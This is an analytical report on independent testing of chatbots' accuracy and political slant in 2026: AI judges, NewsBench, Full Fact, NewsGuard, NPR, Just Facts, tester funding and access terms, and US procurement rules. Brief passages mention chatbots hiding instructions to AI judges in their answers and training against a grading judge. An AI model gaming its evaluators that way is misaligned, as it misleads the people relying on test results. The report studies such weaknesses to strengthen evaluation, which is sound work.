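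AI judges have the same limitation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models. Replacing a human judge with an older AI model could therefore hide improvements in newer models.

People supervising an AI judge may not notice its mistakes, either. In a study by He and colleagues, participants trusted false headlines more when a bot endorsed them, even though they could ask it as many questions as they liked.

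Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A rater who has never heard of Pennsylvania's dispute over undated ballots can still read the appeals court's ruling and see whether the chatbot described it correctly. The evaluator should supply such documents itself, because a chatbot could cite a real ruling that a later one has overturned. This approach works less well for questions such as the effect of minimum wages, where a rater may need years of training to tell a good study from a bad one. The evaluator should then hire specialists with different views, and give no verdict if they cannot settle the matter.

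As with a cross-party panel, the evaluator should test its raters on planted answers that specialists have already checked. If the raters reject 10% of the correct answers, the evaluator cannot claim to distinguish a chatbot with a 3% error rate from one with a 5% error rate.

### A panel of rival companies' models

An evaluator could use models from several competing companies to judge every answer, so that no single company decides the results. This would also reduce the effect of favouritism. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine AI judges across 39 models and found that all nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

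An evaluator can bar each AI judge from grading its own company's chatbot, but this skews the scores if some judges are stricter than others. Suppose judges A, B and C, from most lenient to strictest, mark 6%, 8% and 10% of the same answers wrong. If their companies' chatbots are equally good, B and C give A's chatbot an average error rate of 9%, while A and B give C's chatbot 7%. The evaluator has to either correct for strictness, using a set of answers that all the judges grade, or use only judges from companies whose chatbots it isn't testing.

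Rival models can also have opposite political leanings. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Choosing a candidate is also different from judging a fact. But partisans would find a verdict harder to dismiss if two such models both marked an answer wrong.

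Those leanings may not last. A year earlier, Americans had perceived Grok as the most left-leaning major model. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases in the Convovo study when it had no web access, so its choices seem to have depended heavily on the sources it found. The researchers also noticed extra instructions that the user could not see in some of its requests. An evaluator should therefore give every judge the same documents and switch off web search. Where possible, it should also run at least one openly available model on its own computers, so that no company can change that judge during a test.

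A panel of AI judges would be least effective against errors that the models share. If three judges are each wrong about 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of the time. If half of each judge's errors are shared by all three, that rises to 5.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cites research suggesting that stronger models can make more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

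Chatbots have already made shared errors on political subjects. In June 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked 11 leading chatbots whether flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran. Six repeated this false claim as fact, so a majority vote would have rated it true. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also called it true. The chatbots' outdated answers about Pennsylvania ballots were another shared error.

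Competition might not expose such mistakes. If every company's chatbot makes the same error, no company gains from a judge that catches it. A company might also train its chatbot to write answers that AI judges favour, or to hide instructions to the judge in its answers. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges are vulnerable to this kind of attack.

An evaluator could therefore use the panel to decide which answers people should review. Suppose three models judge 2,500 answers and agree on 2,000 of them. People would review the other 500, plus a random 150 of the unanimous verdicts, at a cost of about $19,500 instead of $75,000 for checking everything. If they found six of the 150 were wrong, the evaluator could estimate that about 80 of the 2,000 unanimous verdicts were wrong, and would need to publish that estimate with the results.

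## What do today's independent tests of chatbots find, and do they agree?

In 2026 several organisations outside the AI companies tested chatbots on news and elections, and their results look very different. On the day before the midterms, The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026) compared reports from eight news outlets, in which chatbot error rates ranged from 5.1% to almost 40%. The testers asked different questions in different months and defined errors differently. No two of the main tests scored the same answers, so the published rates cannot show whether the testers would agree.

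### How NewsBench works

Forum AI's NewsBench goes furthest in combining human experts with AI judges. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, describe the process:

1. Forum AI interviewed senior practitioners from journalism, policy, intelligence and government about how they judge political information, and turned their answers into written standards.
2. Specialists, such as an investigative reporter and a regional expert at a foreign policy institute, tried out the standards. Forum AI revised the wording until their agreement levelled off.
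3. The specialists labelled about 2,500 examples, each working alone, and senior experts settled disagreements.
4. Forum AI wrote matching instructions for AI judges and compared the judges' verdicts with the experts' labels. An AI coding agent suggested changes wherever agreement was low.
5. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered 3,135 prompts, and the judges graded the roughly 12,500 answers.

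Almost half of the prompts came from Reddit, social media and online forums. Experts wrote 750 more, and Forum AI generated the other 885, partly to balance prompts that favoured one side. About a third concern current events.

To grade factuality, software splits an answer into separate claims. A judge checks each claim, searching the web if necessary, and the answer passes only if none is false. For neutrality, a judge classifies the prompt, for example as a loaded question or one about values, and follows a flowchart for that type. If the answer fails, another judge decides whether it leans left, right or neither. For source quality, a judge sorts the cited sources into six types and flags state-controlled media outlets, and a formula turns the results into a score out of 100.

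### Errors, slant and sources

These are the results for the models as they were on 10 May 2026:

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false claim | 8.9% | 24.6% | 41.1% | 42.9% |
| Claims per answer | 13.9 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Share of claims that were false | 0.85% | 3.07% | 4.30% | 3.62% |
| Answers that failed on neutrality | 25.2% | 17.0% | 17.8% | 29.9% |
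| Direction of slanted answers | 15.5 left for each right | 4.9 left for each right | 12.7 left for each right | 4.2 right for each left |
| Source score | 74.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 73.7 |

Many of the errors were precise details that a reader would be unlikely to question. Forum AI reports that Gemini put the 2026 rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Claude took two quotes that NPR had attributed to Adelita Grijalva and attributed them to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died.

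The slant ratios can mislead on their own because they don't show how often a chatbot was slanted. ChatGPT had the most lopsided ratio, but three-quarters of its answers passed. A ratio can also hide failures in opposite directions. On the voter ID prompts, ChatGPT agreed with both assertions, so it leaned left once and right once, which would look balanced in a ratio. Grok took the conservative position both times, and only Claude and Gemini passed.

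About 15% of all answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, as did 35% of answers to prompts about foreign policy. Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. The source score depends only on the type of source and the state-control flag, so a chatbot could get a good score by citing a government report that does not exist. Forum AI plans to add deductions for invented sources.

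Forum AI's most dramatic claim is that an answer about the midterms had a 90% chance of a material flaw in accuracy, slant or sources. Only about 36% of election answers contained a factual error, so most of the flawed answers must have had problems only with slant or sources. Forum AI's rules for judging slant and sources are easier to dispute than a factual error such as a wrong premium.

### How well the judges matched the experts

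Forum AI tested its judges on examples that it had held back while developing them:

| Task | Agreement among experts (alpha) | AI judge's macro F1 | Share of items on which judge and experts' label matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.75 | 79% |
| State control | 0.69 | 0.95 | 97% |
| Factuality | 0.39 | 0.69 | 74% |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.85 | 86% |
| Left or right lean | 0.65 | 0.73 | 78% |

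Alpha measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The experts agreed least about factuality, with an alpha of 0.39, close to what other researchers found for professional fact-checkers working separately. According to Wilde and colleagues, the experts mostly differed over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they justify "most".

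F1 combines precision and recall, as in DeVerna and colleagues' test of PolitiFact verdicts. For factuality, macro F1 averages the scores for false and true claims, so the rarer false claims count as much as the true ones.

Forum AI designed the factuality test so that about 20% of the claims were false. A judge that called every claim true would therefore have matched the experts on about 80% of them, which is better than the real judge's 74%. But its macro F1 would have been only 0.44, because it would have caught no false claims. The real judge's macro F1 was 0.69, which is clearly better but still far from the maximum of 1.

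Forum AI says in its public summary that its judges reached 86% agreement with the experts. In the paper, that is the neutrality judge's figure, and the factuality judge's is 12 points lower. Readers could easily mistake the 86% for the accuracy of the verdicts on facts, so Forum AI should publish a separate figure for each task wherever it reports the results.

The averages in the paper imply that the factuality judge also wrongly rejected about 27% of the test claims that experts considered true. It must have rejected a smaller share of ordinary true claims, since it flagged at most 4.3% of any chatbot's claims in the main results. The test claims were presumably much harder, so the judge's performance on them does not show how often it wrongly rejects an ordinary true claim.

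A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had flagged as false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the flag was correct or pointed to a real ambiguity, such as an answer saying that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Counting the flags that the experts agreed with as well, Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the judge's flags were correct or defensible.

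The choice of AI judges may also have skewed the scores. The factuality judge combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 was also the ChatGPT model being tested. ChatGPT came first on factuality by a wide margin. Researchers have found that AI judges tend to overrate models from their own company, so some of that lead could be due to bias. A Claude model judged neutrality, although Claude finished slightly behind Gemini. Forum AI could check for this bias by having another company's model regrade a sample of the answers.

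### Small judging errors in long answers

A judge that is nearly always right about single claims can still be wrong about many answers. If it wrongly flags a share *e* of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it marks an answer with *n* true claims as containing an error is:

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 1%, the judge will find an error in about 18% of flawless answers with 20 claims and about 45% of those with 60. A chatbot could therefore halve its apparent error rate by writing shorter answers, without becoming more accurate.

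For NewsBench, the review suggests that the judge wrongly flags somewhat less than 1% of claims. If 15% of the flags on Claude's claims were simply wrong, the judge wrongly flagged about 0.6% of those claims. An error-free answer of Claude's average length would then fail about 10% of the time. That is a substantial distortion, but it cannot explain most of the 41% of answers that did fail.

Longer answers also accumulate more real errors. Gemini and Grok had similar shares of false claims, 3.07% and 3.62%, but Grok's answers were much longer. This is probably the main reason 42.9% of Grok's answers contained an error, compared with 24.6% of Gemini's. Forum AI's results put Grok last by share of answers with an error, but Claude last by share of false claims.

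Both counts are useful. The share of false claims matters to someone who wants one fact from an answer, but anyone who plans to repeat the whole answer needs to know whether it contains any error. An evaluator should publish both counts and say how serious the errors are, since a wrong voting deadline matters more than a market date that is off by one day.

It should also have people recheck some of the flags. NewsBench's judge flagged roughly 5,900 claims across the four chatbots. Rechecking a random 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong flags to within five percentage points. At 15 minutes each, that would take 100 hours and cost $6,000 at $60 an hour.

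### Contestable rules and named experts

Some of NewsBench's results depend on rules that informed people could reject. For example, it classes Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government funds, as state-controlled, along with Russia's RT and China's Xinhua. It does not flag the BBC, NPR or Deutsche Welle because it classes them as editorially independent despite their state funding. That line is defensible, but many journalists would put Al Jazeera much closer to the BBC than to Xinhua.

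If half of the foreign-policy answers with a flagged source had been flagged only for citing Al Jazeera, a rule that didn't count Al Jazeera as state-controlled would lower the share citing state-controlled media from 35% to 17.5%. Forum AI could report the share under both rules. Its neutrality rules are harder for outsiders to examine because the full flowcharts are proprietary, but Wilde and colleagues describe the general principles and acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

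Forum AI tries to reassure sceptics mainly by citing its "bipartisan network" of senior experts, which includes former Cabinet officials and former congressional leaders. These experts have reputations to lose, but their names alone are weak evidence of accuracy. Forum AI describes the 12,542 answers as "expert-judged" in its summary, but AI judges graded them using standards that experts had helped to write.

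Naming a panel's members would be more informative if the evaluator also showed which decisions they made. It could publish the disputed examples that each senior expert settled, with reasons, and any rules that a member opposed. It should also report agreement within and between parties. An overall alpha of 0.39 could mean that all the experts disagreed about equally, or that they disagreed mainly along party lines, which would be far more worrying.

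### Full Fact's daily questions

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact published its benchmark's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks, and its own staff labelled the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that Full Fact tested five models.

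Full Fact scores answers against five criteria:

- Factuality: the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- Transparency: the chatbot names good sources and admits uncertainty.
- Timeliness: the information is current.
- Consistency: the answer stays materially the same over time and when the wording of the question changes.
- Civic responsibility: answers to questions that matter for democracy are balanced and do not spread misinformation.

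Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some models presented old policies or figures as current. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom even though England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. This mistake is similar to missing a change in one American state's ballot law.

The benchmark's main strength is that it repeats its questions daily. This lets Full Fact distinguish persistent errors from occasional ones, which ISD could not do because it ran each prompt once. Full Fact found a handful of clear failures of consistency. Five models answering 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce about 7,700 answers, but these answers cover only 22 questions, so they are much better evidence about consistency than about chatbots' accuracy in general.

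Full Fact listed its questions and its own model answers in an appendix, so critics can challenge the answer key. The questions include contested British subjects, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, but they cannot show how American partisans would react to Full Fact's verdicts.

### NewsGuard's audits and NPR's test

NewsGuard measures something narrower, how often chatbots repeat false claims already circulating. It typically tests 11 chatbots on ten claims from its own database. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the repeat rate at more than 28%. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, an audit published in July, Lin and Blachez (2026) used ten pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated them in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones.

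NewsGuard writes three prompts for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally about the claim, a "leading" prompt assumes it is true, and a "malign actor" prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Critics have called the last two misleading. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that real users also have assumptions or agendas. This is a good defence of leading prompts, but malign prompts mostly test whether a chatbot will help someone deceive others, so the July percentages rightly exclude them.

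With so few claims tested, a few answers can change how chatbots compare. Each chatbot gave 20 answers per language to the innocent and leading prompts combined. Lin and Blachez report that Meta's chatbot was 2.5 times as likely to repeat a false claim in Mandarin as in English, but this compares five answers (25%) with two (10%).

The choice of claims also affects the trend. NewsGuard found that the chatbots repeated false claims in 20% of answers in July 2025 (*July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025) and in 35% a month later (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). Chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month, so the new claims were probably harder. NewsGuard could separate changes in the chatbots from changes in the claims by keeping some of the same claims in every audit.

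NewsGuard also examined chatbots' sources in a September 2026 audit of 168 answers about elections. It found that 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one identified such a site as partisan. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that the progressive networks had published far more often during the period, so this gap does not show that the chatbots preferred them.

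NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a separate test of six chatbots, carried out with NewsGuard in mid-July. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. NPR's journalists checked whether each answer began by correctly rejecting the narrative, analysed it accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. They classed answers that met all three criteria as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled".

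The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR strictly counted muddled answers as failures. Meta's chatbot, for instance, treated a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as genuine, then warned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

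One advantage of NPR's test over the others is that it compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim. Chatbots were less likely than search engines to leave a narrative completely unchallenged, while the AI summaries above search results were more likely to. Users can judge from this comparison whether switching to a chatbot is likely to leave them better informed, which they can't judge from an error rate alone.

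### The Just Facts study

Just Facts, an American research institute, tried to measure falsehoods from each political side. Its president, James Agresti, describes the study in *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), published by Issues & Insights. Welborn (2026) reposted the opening under the same title on the conservative site HotAir.

Just Facts asked paid versions of four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions, each meant to elicit a falsehood popular on one political side. One question was whether government funding per college student had fallen since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had claimed it had, counting only state and local money, but the correct answer was that it had risen. Another question was whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other country, as Donald Trump had said. The correct answer was that it ranked fifth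 among 36 developed nations.

| Correct answers | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions aimed at falsehoods from the right | 94% | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Questions aimed at falsehoods from the left | 75% | 76% | 81% | 84% |

Agresti acknowledges that only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages and the reported total of 74 false answers fit a split of 67 questions about the left's falsehoods and 33 about the right's. If that was the split, Grok's low score on the right's falsehoods came from nine wrong answers.

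A gap between a single chatbot's results on the two sets of questions could also mean that one set was harder. Comparing chatbots avoids this problem because they all answered the same questions. Grok did better than ChatGPT on the left's falsehoods and much worse on the right's, which difficulty alone cannot explain.

Just Facts was unusually open. It finished planning its analysis before asking the chatbots any questions, and published the questions, the replies and the evidence for its answer key. A sceptical Democrat can therefore examine every verdict, which isn't possible with NewsBench because its flowcharts are proprietary.

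Some verdicts would probably be challenged in that examination. One question was whether the total death rate in the main trials of two Covid vaccines was higher among people who took the vaccines or the placebos. Just Facts' answer is "about the same". Claude chose the vaccines, and Just Facts counted this as a falsehood from the right. The death rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group, so Claude's answer matches the raw figures. But a difference that small could be due to chance, which is why a statistician would give Just Facts' answer.

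Many of the questions were available online, which may have helped the chatbots. Just Facts also sought reviews of the study from five people with doctorates. Four replied, all favourably, and one wrote that the left-wing bias of most large language models is real. Liberal readers would find the endorsements more persuasive if they came from people who had expected a different result.

### Do the tests agree?

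A further test, by the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, produced three different error rates that a journalist could accurately quote. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the test covered 151,872 answers from seven AI services. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the error rate in October was 5.1% for all voter questions and 13.9% for questions about how to vote. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) adds that 5.9% of the answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

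The main tests compare as follows:

| Test | Questions | Chatbots | Date | Who rated the answers | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsBench | 3,135 prompts on news and politics | 4 | May 2026 | AI judges using experts' standards | Any false claim in the answer |
| Full Fact | 22 questions, asked daily | 5 | Ten weeks, reported October 2026 | Full Fact's staff | Failure on any of five criteria |
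| NewsGuard | 10 pro-China claims, in two languages | 11 | Published July 2026 | NewsGuard's analysts | Repeating the false claim |
| NPR | 30 questions on 15 false narratives | 6 | Mid-July 2026 | NPR's journalists | Failing to debunk the narrative fully |
| Just Facts | 100 multiple-choice questions | 4 | Published August 2026 | Just Facts | Choosing the wrong option |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Common voter questions in 63 close races | 7 | October 2026 | Dewey Square Group, a contractor | Outdated or inaccurate information |

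NPR and NewsGuard came closest to scoring the same answers. Both asked about a false claim that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition against their president, and Isis Blachez worked on both tests. But they appear to have scored separate sets of answers, because companies were already replying to NewsGuard about its results on 9 July, and NPR's answers date from mid-July.

NewsBench and Just Facts tested the same four model versions, and their results seem to conflict. Claude made errors in 41% of its NewsBench answers and ChatGPT in 9%. But if Just Facts' questions were split 67 to 33, Claude got 84 of them right and ChatGPT 81. Both results can be correct because a NewsBench answer contained many claims and failed if one was false, whereas a multiple-choice answer on Just Facts contained only one claim.

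The different error rates therefore don't show whether the tests agree or conflict. News coverage often overlooks this. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* cites an earlier test in which AI search tools failed more than 60% of the time when asked to identify news articles and credit their publishers. The article says those numbers "have not improved" and cites the NewsBench results as confirmation, but NewsBench did not repeat the task.

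Rankings are a little easier to compare than rates, because each tester gives every chatbot the same questions. ChatGPT did best in NewsBench and in NewsGuard's July audit. In the voter study, it gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in ten, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. The other two results make it less likely that ChatGPT led NewsBench only because NewsBench used an OpenAI judge.

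But rankings can change quickly. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude had the lowest error rate, at 10%, according to The Decoder, while Euronews (2025) reports 40% for ChatGPT. Their NewsBench results nine months later were almost exactly the reverse. New models, different questions or both could explain the change.

The tests agree most on the direction of slant. NewsBench and Just Facts both found that Grok leaned right and the other three leaned left, even though one rated the framing of long answers and the other counted wrong choices. Most of the individual gaps in Just Facts were too small to rule out chance, so the agreement modestly supports the pattern but gives little indication of how large the slant is.

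### Scoring the same answers

The six testers could find out how far they agree by grading a shared sample. Each could contribute 50 saved answers chosen at random, 300 in total. Someone outside the group would remove the chatbots' names and the original verdicts, then divide each answer into a fixed list of claims so that everyone judged the same statements. The testers would grade all 300 answers under their own rules, then again under a common rule they had chosen in advance.

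If they disagreed in the first round but agreed in the second, their different definitions would explain the disagreement. If they still disagreed under the common rule, they would be reading the evidence differently. If they mostly agreed in both rounds, the published rates would differ mainly because the tests used different questions, chatbots and dates.

The two rounds would cost about $54,000 at 15 minutes per answer and $60 an hour, and more if many answers were long. If two testers agreed on 80% of the answers, the margin of error for that rate would be about 4.5 percentage points. The sample might contain some 4,500 claims, enough to measure a 1% rate of wrong flags to within about 0.3 points. The study would also need specialists from both parties to identify wrong flags by checking the disputed claims against original records. They should also check a random sample of the undisputed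 claims, since all six testers could make the same mistake.

The study should also record which party each disputed verdict helps. If Just Facts mostly rejected claims that help Democrats and accepted claims that help Republicans, while Full Fact did the opposite, that would suggest the testers' outlooks were affecting their verdicts. If the disagreements favored each party about equally, a reader who trusted only one of the testers would have some reason to believe the other.

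## How can an arbiter stay independent of AI companies and governments?

Grading a shared sample would cost the six testers about $54,000 between them, and a permanent testing programme would cost far more. Whoever pays gains some influence over the tester, but the kind of pressure depends on the payer:

| Payer | Likely pressure | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies whose chatbots it tests | To go easy on a client | Charge every company the same fee, agreed before the test |
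| Foundations | To pick topics the donor cares about | Take grants for several years that give the donor no say over questions |
| Subscribers | To tell them what they already believe | Publish all verdicts free and charge only for extra services |
| Government | To spare the party in power | Secure money that outlasts the current administration |
| A levy on the AI industry | To adopt a standard that every company finds comfortable | Let a separate body collect a fixed rate |

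If a compulsory levy funds the arbiter, an AI company cannot stop paying because it dislikes its score. If chatbots brought in $50 billion a year, a levy of 0.01% would raise $5 million. But a compulsory levy needs a law, and legislators could later cut the rate. If the levy is voluntary, a company can withdraw, as Meta did when it stopped working with its American fact-checkers.

Government money can damage an arbiter's reputation even if officials never interfere. In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that a State Department office had funded NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, both of which rate news sites. American conservatives understandably objected to their government paying organisations that also rated conservative media.

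### What the testers sell

Press reports differ on Forum AI's legal form, but its finances are those of a business. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* reports that it raised $3 million from investors, led by the venture capital firm Lerer Hippeau, and that some of its experts hold equity. A nonprofit has no equity to give them. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* also describes it as a company. (It could still be a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose.)

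Perplexity's venture fund invested in Forum AI, whose founders, Campbell Brown and Robbie Goldfarb, came from Meta. NewsBench published unflattering results for four competitors of Perplexity and Meta but did not test either company's chatbot. Nothing suggests that Forum AI left them out to protect anyone, but it could remove the doubt by testing them.

Forum AI's products are a bigger problem. For a monthly fee, it evaluates how AI systems handle sensitive subjects, and it also supplies data for training them. *Targeting High-Stakes Domains Requiring Expert Oversight*, a summary of its products, lists AI judges that customers can use to train their models. If a customer trained its chatbot against the judge that grades NewsBench, the chatbot would learn to give answers that judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong. NewsBench's factuality judge often disagreed with the experts in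 testing, so a higher score might not mean more accurate answers. Forum AI should grade its public tests with judges it has never sold.

NewsGuard has a similar conflict. It sells subscriptions, and it licenses its ratings and its database of false claims to companies. It also draws the claims for its chatbot audits from that database, so an AI company that bought a licence could correct its chatbot's answers to those claims before an audit. NewsGuard could withhold some claims from customers until each audit is over.

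Full Fact has been a paid fact-checking partner of Meta, which makes a chatbot. That doesn't mean Full Fact's benchmark favours anyone, but any such payments should be disclosed alongside the scores.

Organisations that test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour have attracted far more money. METR, one such nonprofit, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than 20 times Forum AI's first funding round. Funders can evidently support independent testing on a large scale, though fewer may want to pay for verdicts on voter ID and immigration.

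### Access and the right to publish

AI companies can also influence a tester by controlling what it sees and publishes. Safety evaluators have the most experience with this, because they need internal records that customers can't get.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work on site. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited publishing rights.

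OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI has spread access across more organisations, while Anthropic has given one of them unusually deep access, but both companies still decide who gets access.

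METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how redactions can leave readers too optimistic about a company's monitoring, with no way to tell. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment (their pursuit of aims their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

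METR could at least tell readers which way the nonpublic evidence pointed. For an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR staff read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that relied on nonpublic evidence and included a section on redaction decisions.

Companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

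A truthfulness evaluator needs much less access. It can buy an account, ask its questions and save the answers, so a company cannot block the main test by refusing to cooperate. Inside access would help it learn a few more things, such as which hidden instructions a chatbot receives, when the company changed them, and how often errors occur in real conversations.

Redactions could easily distort the results of such an inquiry. Suppose an evaluator finds 40 slanted answers, 20 favouring each party, and the company removes ten of the pro-Democratic ones because they reveal its hidden instructions. Readers would see twice as many answers favouring Republicans as Democrats, even if the company had a valid reason for every cut. Delays can do as much harm. If an evaluator finished a report on 10 October and the company held it up for 30 days, voters would read it after the election.

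An evaluator should therefore insist on these terms:

- It can publish any verdict, score or total without the company's approval, and the totals include answers that the company has redacted.
- The company can redact only personal data, security details and trade secrets, and an outside lawyer settles disputes about what qualifies.
- The evaluator marks every redaction and tells readers whether the hidden material made its conclusion better or worse for the company.
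- Delays last no longer than the ten working days allowed for a reply, and none apply to urgent errors about voting.
- The company announces changes to the model and its hidden instructions during the test.
- The company cannot end access because of an unfavourable finding.

The evaluator should also run its main test through ordinary accounts that the company cannot recognise. Otherwise, the company could give the evaluator a more careful version of the chatbot than the public gets. If a company rejects these terms, the evaluator can publish the results of that test alone and name the terms the company refused.

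### The US government as a buyer

Governments can put pressure on AI companies through what they buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two conditions for the large language models federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put objectivity and historical and scientific evidence first, and admit uncertainty when good sources conflict or leave gaps. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires that models not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers not deliberately build partisan judgments into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

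The government's budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December. The memo, M-26-04, is by its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Every vendor has to supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model, the whole system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores;
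- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more, especially if the public will use the model. It may request the hidden instructions, the content filters, the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's laws. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays to remove the system.

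Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must add the terms to new contracts and, where practicable, to existing ones before extending them. The rules exempt national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there too. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

The memo doesn't require agencies to publish vendors' documents or their own assessments, so outsiders can see little of how agencies apply it. Shortly before the deadline, Hall wrote in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* that agencies were rushing and had no established procedure to follow. Two weeks after the deadline, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

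The administration has a reasonable case for setting conditions on the AI models it buys. A buyer can specify what it wants, and the order tells the government to be hesitant about regulating models sold privately. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images, which were inaccurate by any party's standard. The order's definition of truth-seeking, which emphasizes admitting uncertainty, is also close to what an impartial arbiter would want.

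The main objection is that officials would end up deciding what is true. *Trump's 'truth seeking' AI executive order is a complex, expensive policy* (Gross, 2025) quotes Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy. Ferraro supports testing for bias but could not tell what the order prohibits beyond political speech the administration dislikes. Law professor Peter Salib asked whether data on racial wealth inequality over 150 years would count as DEI.

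Salib's question is a serious one because the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI includes. Researchers study both empirically, and an accurate answer may have to describe what they found. The budget office's version of the neutrality principle omits "such as DEI", which makes it more even-handed but leaves agencies to decide what counts as dogma. A future Democratic administration could apply the same procedure to a different list.

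The government is also a party to some of the disputes an arbiter would judge. For example, the Justice Department has asked the Supreme Court to review a ruling that Pennsylvania counties cannot reject a ballot over its date. If a chatbot correctly tells voters that counties cannot do this, an official who thinks the ruling is wrong could mistake the accurate answer for a partisan one.

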